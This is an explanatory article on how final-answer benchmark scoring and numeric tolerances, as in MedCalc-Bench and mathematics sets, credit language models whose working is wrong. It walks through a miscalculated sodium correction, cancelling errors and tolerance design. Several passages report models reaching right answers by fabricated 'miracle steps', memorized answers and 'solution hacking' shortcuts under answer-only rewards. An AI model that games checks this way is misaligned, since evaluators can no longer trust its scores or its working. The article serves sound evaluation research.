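# How final-answer scoring hides wrong reasoning in language models' calculations

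## How a wrong calculation is marked correct

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text, including the working and result of a calculation. Researchers usually test how well a model calculates by giving it questions with known answers and counting how often its last number matches the known answer. The share that matches is the model's final-answer score. The score does not depend on the formula the model chose, the inputs it took from the question or its arithmetic, so a model can get full credit for a wrong calculation that ends in the right number.

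### A sodium correction

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes one such calculation. The patient is a 57-year-old man with a diabetic foot and unstable circulation. His sodium is 127 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre) and his glucose is very high, at 527 mg/dL. The task is to calculate his corrected sodium at admission using the Hillier equation of 1999.

Sodium needs correcting here because glucose that builds up outside the cells draws water out of them, and the water dilutes the sodium in the blood. Once treatment brings the glucose down, the water goes back and the sodium rises. The corrected figure predicts where it will settle, and Ing, Ganta and colleagues (2020), in *The Corrected Serum Sodium Concentration in Hyperglycemic Crises*, recommend it as a guide to which fluids the patient should receive. The Hillier equation adds 0.024 for every mg/dL of glucose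 above 100:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248

The model wrote:

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432

The question comes from MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculation problems. For questions like this one, the scoring rule accepts any number within 5% of the correct answer, which here means anything from 130.39 to 144.11. The model's answer fell within that range and got full credit.

The model took the right sodium and glucose values from the patient's notes and did the multiplication (0.016 × 527 = 8.432) and addition correctly. But its formula was wrong in two places. The coefficient should be 0.024, and the model should have subtracted 100 from the glucose value before multiplying. Wang and colleagues caught the case by checking the formula, inputs, arithmetic and answer separately. They call the coefficient "hallucinated", the usual word in the field for content that a model makes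 up.

That description is not quite right, because 0.016 has a source. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, gives two equations for corrected sodium, Katz's from 1973 and Hillier's from 1999. Both subtract 100 from the glucose, and they differ only in the coefficient, 0.016 for Katz and 0.024 for Hillier. EBMcalc's *Sodium Correction in Hyperglycemia (Katz 1973)* uses the same Katz equation. Katz derived his coefficient theoretically. In *Hyponatremia*, Hillier and colleagues (1999) infused six healthy volunteers with dextrose until their glucose passed 600 mg/dL. Sodium fell by an average of 2.4 mEq/L for every 100 mg/dL rise in glucose, compared with Katz's 1.6. Doctors still disagree about which equation to use. Ing and colleagues side with Katz, largely on evidence from dialysis patients, and Broman and Forsal (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of the relationship between glucose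 and sodium*, applied both corrections to the records of 9,863 intensive-care patients.

The model most likely used Katz's coefficient in an answer about Hillier's equation and dropped the subtraction that both equations include. The output is not proof of this, because a model that was guessing might also have produced 0.016. Either way, the model's formula, 0.016 times the full glucose value, matches neither equation.

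The two mistakes also pull in opposite directions, as the four possible combinations show.

| Coefficient | With "− 100" | Without "− 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.024 (Hillier) | 137.25, the right answer | 139.65 |
| 0.016 (Katz) | 133.83 | 135.43, the model's answer |

The wrong coefficient alone would have made the model's answer 3.4 too low. The model also failed to subtract 100, which added 1.6 and left the answer only 1.8 too low. At a glucose of 300 mg/dL, the two errors would have cancelled out, because 0.024 × 200 and 0.016 × 300 both equal 4.8.

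The 5% rule would have accepted the answer even without this luck. The question already supplied 127 of the correct answer's 137, so the model had to calculate only the remaining 10. Ing and colleagues report that correction factors in the literature range from 1.35 to 4.0 per 100 mg/dL. For this patient, those factors give corrected values from 132.8 to 144.1, all of which pass. The score therefore does not show whether the model used the equation named in the question.

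The effect of this error on the patient is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that in someone critically ill, an error of two points can lead to the wrong fluids or insulin. But 135.4 and 137.2 are both within Broman and Forsal's normal range of 135 to 145, and a doctor might well treat the patient the same way at either value. The greater worry is that the model might use the same formula again. For a patient with the same sodium and a glucose of 1,000 mg/dL, the Hillier equation gives 148.6, which is above the normal range, while the model's formula gives 143.0, which is within it. The 5% rule would mark the model's answer correct in this case too.

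### Why graders look only at the answer

MedCalc-Bench is a benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. The answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct for a question is the reference answer, and together these form the answer key. For numerical answers, the makers may also set a tolerance, which is how far a number can be from the reference answer and still count as correct. The tolerance can be absolute, such as ±0.005, or relative, like the ±5% in the sodium case.

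A model often writes out its working before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This helps. In *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 got 20.8% of the questions right when asked for only the answer and 37.9% when asked to reason step by step first. Both scores depended only on the final answer.

There are good practical reasons to score only the final answer. A program can compare the last number with the answer key at almost no cost and without an expert, and it gets the same result every time. Kearns adds that most benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat the measurement. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a reference answer for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings.

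Developers also use this comparison to train models, by rewarding answers that match the key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says this method took models from poor to near-perfect results within a year in mathematics competitions that ask mainly for a final answer. The report nonetheless calls it an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because a model can also reach the right answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". The missing "− 100" is an example of a fortunate error.

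Comparing final answers can reject a correct solution or accept a flawed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly and lose the mark by writing the answer in an unexpected format. The opposite error is a false positive, a solution that earns credit for its final answer although its steps are wrong or do not support that answer. Better software for reading answers does not prevent false positives. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) grades medical-physics calculations with a program that converts units and handles variant notation, but a pass confirms only that the number is within the tolerance, not that the model followed the protocol.

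This matters mainly because people treat the score, which only counts matching answers, as a measure of ability. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the task is to give a short answer, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Inferring the phenomenon from the metric requires assuming that a solution with the correct answer has actually exercised the ability the question was meant to assess, as Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

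It is often reasonable to assume that a correct answer came from sound working, since unsound working usually produces a wrong number. The reliability of this assumption depends on how often unsound working still produces an acceptable number. Suppose that 50 of 100 solutions are sound and all earn credit, and that one in five of the unsound ones also lands within the tolerance. The model then scores 60%, and 10 of its 60 credited answers, or one in six, rest on unsound working. Wider tolerances, errors that cancel out, and answers memorized during training all raise that proportion.

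### The design of MedCalc-Bench

Khandekar and colleagues built MedCalc-Bench because earlier medical benchmarks mostly asked multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whereas doctors regularly calculate. They chose 55 calculators from MDCalc's "popular" list and assembled 1,047 cases. Each case has a patient note, a question asking for a specific value, a reference answer and a step-by-step explanation of how to reach it. For 34 of the calculators, they found suitable notes in a collection of more than 180,000 public ones. GPT-4 extracted the values each calculation needed, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. For the other 21, the team made up the notes, using templates for the equations and asking clinicians to write the notes for the scoring rules.

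Of the 55 calculators, 36 are equation-based, like the sodium correction. For these, the model puts values into a formula and gets a number or a date. The other 19 are rule-based, like the HEART score, which gives a patient one point for being between 45 and 64 and two for being over 65. Findings such as the heart tracing add further points, and the answer is the total. The rule for marking an answer correct depends on the type of output.

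| Type of question | Calculators | Cases | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for laboratory values, physical measurements and doses | 33 | 607 | Within 5% of the reference answer |
| Equations for dates | 3 | 60 | Exact match |
| Rule-based scores | 19 | 380 | Exact match |

The 5% tolerance applies to 58% of the cases. In the others, a close but inexact answer is marked wrong, though a total can be right even when the points that make it up are wrong.

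Khandekar and colleagues examined the models' reasoning only where the final answer was wrong. They had GPT-4 sort those failures by the earliest mistake: not knowing the equation or rule, taking the wrong values from the note, or miscalculating. When GPT-4 itself answered step by step without a worked example, 57% of its failures began with the wrong equation or rule. The sodium answer contains this kind of mistake, but it would not have been counted because its final answer passed the grading rule.

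The 2024 scores, the best of which was GPT-4's 50.9% with a worked example in the prompt, are out of date. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, used MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected successor with 1,100 test cases. Giving a mid-range model the formula along with the question raised its score from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated a ceiling of 95% to 97% by running the stronger GPT-5.2-Thinking on the cases the mid-range model still failed. Models have become far better at producing the expected number, but answers are still marked by the 2024 rule, which allows a 5% error either way for equations and requires an exact match for clinical scores.

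### Three faults behind a right answer

The sodium answer contains a false step, which is an incorrect formula, input or piece of arithmetic in the working. The final answer is still marked correct because the error is small, cancels out another error or doesn't affect the result. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 in a question that asks only for the absolute value of x. Anyone who knows the right formula or can redo the arithmetic can catch a false step.

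An unsupported step is harder to catch, because the statement may be true even though the model gives no reason for it. Mang and colleagues describe a model that has to find every pair of functions satisfying a certain equation. It tries two pairs, both of which fail, and then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks this pair for n = 1 and declares it the only solution. They call such a jump a "miracle step". The same solution also contains a false step, a miscalculated function that does not affect the answer. A miracle step is one kind of fabricated step, which is a formula, value or calculation that the model states without support in the question, in accepted knowledge or in its own earlier steps. The word "fabricated" does not imply intent, and a fabricated step can be true, like this pair of functions, or false, like the sodium formula.

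Working can also be free of both faults and still avoid what the question was meant to test. Ren and colleagues describe a problem in which the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product. The question was meant to test a derivation in number theory, but the model searched for the answer instead. A shortcut solution like this reaches the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling it instead of using the intended derivation. Ren and colleagues call the practice "solution hacking".

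Ren and colleagues slightly overstate their complaint about this example when they write that the search verifies only that the six numbers match the given product. A whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way, so if the primality tests were right, the match proves the answer. Their remaining objection concerns the purpose of the question, and a grader can judge it only by knowing which methods the examiner would accept. They recognise that the technique alone does not determine whether a solution is legitimate. By their definition, trying out candidate roots of an equation is legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every candidate. A grader who reads the prime-number solution line by line, looking only for errors, may find nothing to mark down.

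## Setting the tolerance on a numeric answer

A little algebra shows which mistakes a tolerance will hide. If a is the reference answer, an absolute tolerance δ accepts any answer x for which

|x − a| ≤ δ

and a relative tolerance τ accepts any answer for which

|x − a| ≤ τ|a|

At τ = 0.05, scoring accepts answers from 19 to 21 when the reference answer is 20, and from 1,900 to 2,100 when it is 2,000. A relative tolerance is convenient for a benchmark with many kinds of quantity because the same setting applies to all of them, whatever their units. The number of wrong calculations it accepts depends on the formula and the patient.

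### When a wrong formula passes

Suppose that the right formula gives f for a certain patient, that the model uses a wrong formula giving g, and that its arithmetic is correct. The model gets credit whenever

|g − f| ≤ τ|f|

This is the masking condition. Because both f and g change with the inputs, the same mistake can produce an answer that passes for one patient and fails for another.

Take again the patient with a sodium of 127, but let his glucose vary, and write d for the amount by which it exceeds 100 mg/dL. The Hillier equation gives 127 + 0.024d. A model that uses 0.016 instead of 0.024, but remembers to subtract 100, gets 127 + 0.016d, which is too low by 0.008d. It passes if

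0.008d ≤ 0.05 × (127 + 0.024d)

The right side equals 6.35 + 0.0012d, so the condition holds for d up to 6.35 / 0.0068, or about 934. An answer calculated with the wrong coefficient therefore gets full credit up to a glucose of about 1,034 mg/dL.

A model could also skip the correction and copy the 127 from the patient's notes. That answer is too low by 0.024d, and the same working gives a limit on d of 6.35 / 0.0228, or about 278. The uncorrected answer therefore passes up to a glucose of about 378 mg/dL.

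A large error in the correction can pass because the 5% tolerance applies to the whole answer, including the large baseline that the question supplies. If τ is the tolerance, B the baseline and c the correction, a proportional error in the correction passes if it is at most τ(1 + B/c). For the original patient, with a glucose of 527, B is 127 and c is 10.25, so the correction can be wrong by up to 67% and still pass.

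Calcium has the same problem. Doctors often correct it for low albumin by adding 0.8 mg/dL for every g/dL that albumin is below 4. If calcium is 8.0 and albumin is 3.5, the corrected value is 8.4, and a 5% tolerance allows an error of 0.42. The correction is only 0.4, so the uncorrected value passes.

### Wrong inputs

The masking condition works for misread inputs too, with g as the right formula applied to the wrong value. The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys remove waste from the blood:

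(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

At age 60 the first bracket, 140 minus age, is 80, so misreading the age by 4 years changes the answer by exactly 5% and passes a 5% tolerance. Misreading it by 5 years fails. At age 85 the bracket is only 55, and a misreading of 3 years already fails. The result for women is multiplied by 0.85, and forgetting this factor makes the answer 17.6% too high at any age, so it always fails.

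Wang and colleagues list that omission among the common errors, along with treating a creatinine of 134 μmol/L as 134 mg/dL. The unit error makes the clearance about 88 times too small, so the answer fails under any sensible tolerance. With a smaller error in creatinine, whether the answer passes depends on the correct value. Reading 1.1 for 1.0 lowers the result by 9% and fails, while reading 2.1 for 2.0 lowers it by 4.8% and passes.

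Where a formula raises an input to a power, there is a quick approximation for small errors:

relative error in the output ≈ exponent × relative error in the input

Taking a square root roughly halves a small percentage error, and cubing roughly triples it. A 5% tolerance on the answer therefore allows an error of about 10% in an input under a square root, but only about 1.7% in an input that the formula cubes. For example, one common formula for body surface area takes the square root of height times weight, so a weight that is 10% too high makes the area only 4.9% too high, and the answer passes. A 2% error in a sphere's radius changes its volume by about 6%, so that answer fails.

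### Answers on either side of a cut-off

Doctors often act on whether a number is above or below a threshold. The estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is another measure of kidney function, and a value below 60 for at least three months is a criterion for chronic kidney disease. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, the 2021 version of the standard CKD-EPI equation gives an eGFR of 62.9. A 5% tolerance accepts anything from 59.8 to 66.0, so a model could put him below 60 and still get full credit. The tolerance can accept an answer on the wrong side of 60 whenever the reference answer is between about 57.1 and 63.2.

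A benchmark could require a model's answer to fall on the same side of the threshold as the reference answer. This works when the reference answer is well away from the threshold. But if the threshold is 60 and the reference answer is 60.1, the rule would fail a model that rounded an intermediate value and got 59.9. For cases that close, it is better to change the patient's values so that the reference answer is further from the threshold.

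### The case for allowing some error

Sound calculations can end in different numbers. Suppose a 60-year-old man weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 134 μmol/L. Dividing by 88.4 converts this to 1.5158 mg/dL, and Cockcroft-Gault gives a clearance of 51.31. A model that first rounds the creatinine to 1.52 gets 51.17. Few people would call that a mistake, but the answer falls outside a tolerance of ±0.005.

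Published versions of a formula can differ by more than this. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes recall a different valid version from the one the benchmark uses, such as the 2009 CKD-EPI equation instead of the 2021 one. For the man with an eGFR of 62.9, the 2009 equation gives 59.3 (without its adjustment for Black patients), which is 5.7% lower and so fails even with a 5% tolerance. Naming the version in the question is safer than widening the tolerance to accept both, which would also accept more real mistakes.

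*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a strict tolerance can lower a model's score. The benchmark covers wireless networks, from textbook problems to bandwidth allocation. Its usual scoring gives full credit for a number within 1% of the reference answer, 0.9 for one within 5%, 0.7 for one within 10% and nothing beyond that. GPT-4o scored 68.00% on this scale, but 51.82% when answers had to be "exact", meaning within 0.1%.

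The 16 points are an upper limit on what was unfairly lost under the strict rule. Tong and colleagues treat the loss as harmless imprecision, and some of it surely is, since their own system, which runs calculations in Python, lost only 5.59 points. But they classified GPT-4o's errors only among the answers it got wrong, and 31% of those came from a misapplied formula. A misapplied formula that gave a result within 10% of the correct answer would have scored at least 0.7 and been left out of that classification.

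Their grader also gives zero for a wrong unit, however close the number, which a tolerance alone cannot do. For example, 30 dBm is a power of one watt and 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000, but a program that compared only the numbers would treat them as equal.

### Is 5% wide or tight?

Wang and colleagues call MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance "wide", while Krohn-Grimberghe, who audited the benchmark, calls it "tight". Both descriptions are fair because they concern different mistakes.

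Wang and colleagues looked for wrong steps that earned credit. When a formula adds a small amount to a large baseline, as the sodium correction does, a 5% tolerance allows large errors in the amount added. Krohn-Grimberghe looked at why models failed, and found that they often got logarithms and powers of decimals slightly wrong, enough to put the answer outside the tolerance. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, for example, multiplies by 0.9938 to the power of the patient's age. At 60, the correct factor is 0.689. A model that uses the right formula and inputs but estimates this factor as 0.65 gets an eGFR that is 5.6% too low, and receives no credit.

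Widening the tolerance would help with the eGFR but make the sodium problem worse. A better remedy is to let the model run code. The small loss of Tong and colleagues' Python system suggests that the arithmetic is then nearly exact, so the tolerance has to allow only for rounding, constants and valid variants.

### What happens when the tolerance changes

Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025), in *ChartAgent*, scored the same kind of answers at six tolerances. ChartAgent is a system that answers questions about charts by measuring bars, slices and lines with image tools. The researchers compared it with other models on ChartBench, where most charts do not have their values printed on them.

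| Tolerance | ChartAgent | GPT-4o | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.16% | 39.19% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 59.84% | 42.14% | 17.70 |
| 3% | 67.84% | 46.48% | 21.36 |
| 5% | 71.39% | 54.53% | 16.86 |
| 10% | 76.63% | 57.76% | 18.87 |
| 15% | 79.53% | 63.48% | 16.05 |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that ChartAgent's advantage does not depend much on the usual 5% tolerance. ChartAgent leads at every tolerance, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which strict tolerance is used. At 0.1% the two systems are almost level, probably because nobody can read an unlabelled bar to one part in a thousand. At that tolerance, systems mostly get credit for questions whose answers can be read off exactly, which hides a real difference in skill.

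In the sweep, DePlot, an older chart-reading model, scores 41.39% with a 5% tolerance but 40.33% with a 10% tolerance. A wider tolerance cannot lower the score for the same set of answers, because every answer within 5% is also within 10%. At least one of these figures probably comes from a different run or set of questions, so small differences between columns deserve little weight.

The evidence on rankings has a larger anomaly. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A small language model, phi4-mini, judged most of the answers under three different instructions, which allowed no rounding, rounding within 0.1% and rounding within 1%. Pall reports that seven models moved by four or more ranks, and that LLaMA-3.3-70B dropped from 3rd to 10th.

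The ranking method exaggerates these moves. Five models tied for second place under the exact rule, and Pall ranked the next model third instead of seventh. As a result, Gemma 3 4B is counted as moving from 7th to 11th, although it came last at all three tolerances. With ordinary ranks, which skip the places taken up by a tie, five models moved by four or more places, and LLaMA-3.3-70B went from 7th to 11th.

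The tolerance itself cannot explain the moves either. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower when the judge was told to allow a 1% error than when it was told to allow no error, which is impossible if the judge applied the rule as written. Pall measured how phi4-mini reacts to a change in the wording of its instructions. This is a useful warning about judges, but it does not show that rankings depend on the size of the tolerance.

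Tong and colleagues' results include a small example without this flaw. Under the tolerant score, GPT-4o clearly beat ADAS, a system that designs its own workflows, by 68.00% to 62.32%. Under the exact rule, GPT-4o lost that lead. ADAS scored 52.07% and GPT-4o 51.82%, a difference too small to call ADAS better, though the published table still ranks ADAS below GPT-4o.

Kaur and colleagues had already warned that language models may enforce a numeric threshold inconsistently. In their grading, GPT-4o only puts the two answers into the same format, and a program compares them. The formatting step also needs care. In one of their examples, it changes the response "5K" to 5 to match a reference answer of 5. This is correct if the chart's axis is in thousands, but otherwise it leads the program to accept an answer that is a thousand times too large.

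### Rules in use

Benchmarks differ widely in the error they allow. Wang and colleagues check arithmetic with the strictest rule here, which they took from the MDCalc website. The tolerance is ±0.05 if the model gives one decimal place and ±0.005 if it gives two or more, so a model can get a wider tolerance by giving fewer decimals.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests recall of facts, sets a separate margin for each numeric question based on the size and kind of the answer. Counts of up to 50 generally have to be exact, quantities from 51 to 10,000 get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones get about 5%. Only 6% of the numeric questions fell into the 5% group. Adding these ranges to the answer key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

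Haas and colleagues also departed from these percentages where they made no sense. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, they accepted answers from 33.7586 to 33.8022. A 1% band would have allowed an error of more than 35 km, and its width would have depended on the city's distance from Greenwich. A relative tolerance is a poor choice for any scale with an arbitrary zero, such as longitude or temperature in Celsius.

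*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a nuclear-engineering benchmark, has the widest tolerance. It accepts errors of up to 15% to allow for rounding and slightly different constants. One of its questions shows why this can be reasonable. It asks how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the reference answer is 200 kg. The true figure depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question does not state. For fuel enriched to 3%, a plant that leaves 0.2% needs about 183 kg and one that leaves 0.3% needs about 219 kg, so both answers pass. A calculation that leaves out the waste gives 141 kg, which fails.

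The tolerance Yuchi and colleagues use does not always enforce correct reasoning, although they write that it does. It does catch the obvious mistake in the uranium question. The sodium case is a good test because its wrong answers are known. The table applies each rule to the original patient, for whom the correct answer is 137.25. The last column shows the result of subtracting the correction instead of adding it.

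| Rule | Accepted range | Model's answer, 135.43 | No correction, 127 | Correction subtracted, 116.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 (MDCalc style, two decimals) | 137.243 to 137.253 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ±1% (SimpleQA Verified, medium quantities) | 135.88 to 138.62 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ±5% (MedCalc-Bench) | 130.39 to 144.11 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| ±15% (NuclearQAv2) | 116.66 to 157.84 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

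At 15%, a model could correct the sodium in the wrong direction and still get full credit.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead fits an absolute tolerance to the particular question in 36 of its 146 problems, which ask an AI system to analyse data on gene activity in tissue. It does this because competent analysts make different choices with such data. One question about the mix of cell types allows ±10, and another allows ±5. Before release, the researchers also told AI agents to guess the answers from prior knowledge without looking at the data, and removed the problems that could be solved this way, including any with a tolerance wide enough for a guess to pass.

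### A procedure for setting the band

The masking condition can be used in advance, before any model takes the test.

1. Calculate the reference answer, then the other answers that a sound solution might give. These come from reasonable rounding, alternative constants and any version of the formula that the question leaves open.
2. List the plausible wrong formulas: an older version, a rival's coefficient, a missing term, a missing factor for sex, a reversed sign.
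3. List the plausible wrong inputs. Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes take values from the wrong hospital admission, so every other sodium or creatinine in the notes belongs on this list, as does the right value in the wrong unit.
4. Calculate the answer that each of these mistakes would produce.
5. Choose a tolerance that is at least as large as the greatest error in a sound answer and smaller than the least error in a wrong one.

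For the sodium patient, a sound solution might give 137.248, 137.25, 137.2 or 137, all within 0.25 of the reference answer. The wrong answers include 135.43, 133.83, 139.65, 127 and 116.75, and the nearest is 1.8 away. Any absolute tolerance between 0.25 and 1.8 separates the two groups, and ±0.5 would work well. The 5% rule allows ±6.9, so it accepts 135.43, 133.83 and 139.65 as correct.

Sometimes no such gap exists, because a wrong answer is closer to the reference than a sound one is. The test case then has to change. A higher glucose makes the choice of sodium coefficient matter more, and an older patient makes a misread age matter more in Cockcroft-Gault. The question can also ask for the correction alone, without adding it to the measured sodium. For the sodium patient, the correct answer would then be 10.25, and a 5% tolerance would allow ±0.51. Katz's coefficient would give 6.83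 and fail.

This takes more work than setting one percentage for a whole benchmark, but much of it can be automated. A program that already computes the reference answers can also compute the wrong ones from the same patient data. The list of mistakes will never be complete, but running a few models and reading some of the solutions that pass is a good way to find missing ones.

No tolerance can catch a wrong solution that ends in exactly the right number. If two errors cancel, or a model recalls the answer and invents the working, even a tolerance of ±0.005 accepts the result. A tolerance also can't make up for a mistake in the answer key. The accepted range is then centered on the wrong number, so narrowing it only rejects more of the correct answers.

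## How wrong steps reach an exactly right answer

### Wrong points, right total

Clinical scores are marked correct only if they match exactly, but a model can still reach the right score through mistakes that cancel out. CURB-65, which doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A confused 70-year-old with high urea, normal blood pressure and a breathing rate of 24 a minute scores 3, for confusion, urea and age. Breathing counts as fast only from 30 breaths a minute. A model that overlooks the confusion but wrongly gives a point for breathing also gets 3.

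A short calculation shows how often this can happen. Suppose that three of five yes/no criteria are truly present, and that a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right in 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, of cases. But the total is also right whenever the model misses as many criteria as it wrongly adds:

- one missed and one added: (3 × 0.2 × 0.8²) × (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.1229
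- two missed and two added: (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) × 0.2² = 0.0038

That brings the share of right totals to 45.4%. In about 28% of those (12.7 out of 45.4), the model misjudged at least one item. This second share falls quickly as the model gets better at judging single items.

| Accuracy on each item | All five items right | Total right | Right totals that rest on wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.8% | 37.0% | 54.6% |
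| 80% | 32.8% | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 6.9% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 1.6% |

With longer checklists, a larger share of the right totals contain mistakes that cancel. With ten criteria, five of them present, and the same 80% accuracy on each criterion, that share is two-thirds.

Real errors are not independent, which can push these figures either way. A model that reads notes too generously adds points and rarely misses any, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. But if it files a real finding under the wrong criterion, it loses one point and gains another, leaving the total unchanged. The strength of a correct total as evidence also depends on the patient. When all five criteria are present, the model can only miss points, so a total of 5 means every item is right. A correct total of 3 is much weaker evidence, because ten of the 32 possible sets of yes/no answers add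 up to 3, and nine of those ten are wrong.

### Flawed solutions in mathematics

Some mathematics questions discard information in the same way. A competition question may lead to a fraction m/n but ask for m + n, so that the answer is a whole number. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the correct probability is 7/22 and a wrong method gives 9/20. The numerator and denominator add up to 29 in both cases, so the wrong method gets full credit. Fourteen fractions between 0 and 1 have this sum, and asking for the fraction itself would rule out the 13 wrong ones.

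Mang and colleagues catalogued how this happens. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding only correct final answers, and collected four solutions to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions and drafted a list of faults. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions by hand, refined the list and counted how often each fault occurred.

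| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when the solution turns out to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Finding that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it is always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solving a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writing the correct x = 73 on the next line |
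| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does belong to an equilateral triangle |
| Errors that do not affect the outcome | 15 | Getting the imaginary part of a number wrong when the question asks only for the real part |

A solution can look orderly and still reach the right answer by coincidence. In one question, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to find where it started. Undoing a round means reversing all three moves, but the model counted each reversed move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return a point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. If the question had asked where the point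 was after the first round, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

The six faults vary in seriousness. Neglected preconditions, the most common, often take only one extra line to fix, and many teachers would deduct few marks for them, whereas a miracle step has no derivation to repair. Some errors that do not affect the outcome occur in solutions that most readers would call sound. For example, a version of the model that Mang and colleagues had trained differently solved the reflection question properly by proving that two rounds cancel out, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an optional final check. Mang and colleagues call the derivation "rigorous and flawless" but still present the solution as a false positive. Totals from this taxonomy therefore include slips of this kind.

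To see whether stronger models have the same faults, Mang and colleagues built a challenge set of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Annotators then read one solution to each question from each of four leading models of 2025.

| Model | Correct answers out of 32 | Flawed solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 (14%) |
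| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

One of the questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

The answer is one. A sound proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found this pair by trial, tried some others that failed, and declared it the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator, and o4-mini made a mistake in a substitution.

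The percentages do not carry over to ordinary questions. The selection rule picks questions whose answers a weak model can reach without sound working, so it favours answers that are easy to guess or reach by accident. The samples are also small enough that the gap between Gemini and Claude could be chance. o4-mini often left steps out of its write-up, which made its solutions hard to judge and, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, may have raised its rate. The set does show that much stronger models also reach right answers in these ways.

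### Answers available without the reasoning

When a model writes x = −827 and then x = 73, the 73 must come from somewhere other than the written equation. Mang and colleagues suspected memorization, since benchmark questions and answers often end up in training data. They prompted the small model to give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each question. The correct answer was among the 64 for between 33% and 73% of the solutions, depending on the benchmark. For solutions with miracle steps the figure was 83%, against 63% for other false positives. They conclude that the miracle is "an artifact of memory", meaning that the model has memorized the answer, fails to derive it, and inserts the memorized number where the derivation fails.

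The probe shows that the correct answer was often available to the model without written steps, but not where the answer came from. The same paper's limitations section describes the link with memorisation as correlational and lists three other possible explanations: the problems may be simple, the answers may be easy to guess, or the model may be approximating.

With 64 tries, a model could plausibly guess some answers. If the answer is a small count, like the single pair above, trying every whole number from 0 to 63 is certain to find it. Random guessing cannot explain all the results, though. Answers in the AIME, one of the four sources, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time, and the success rate was at least 33% on every benchmark. But a model that can estimate an answer's rough size, or rule out most candidates, would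 do far better than chance without having seen the question before.

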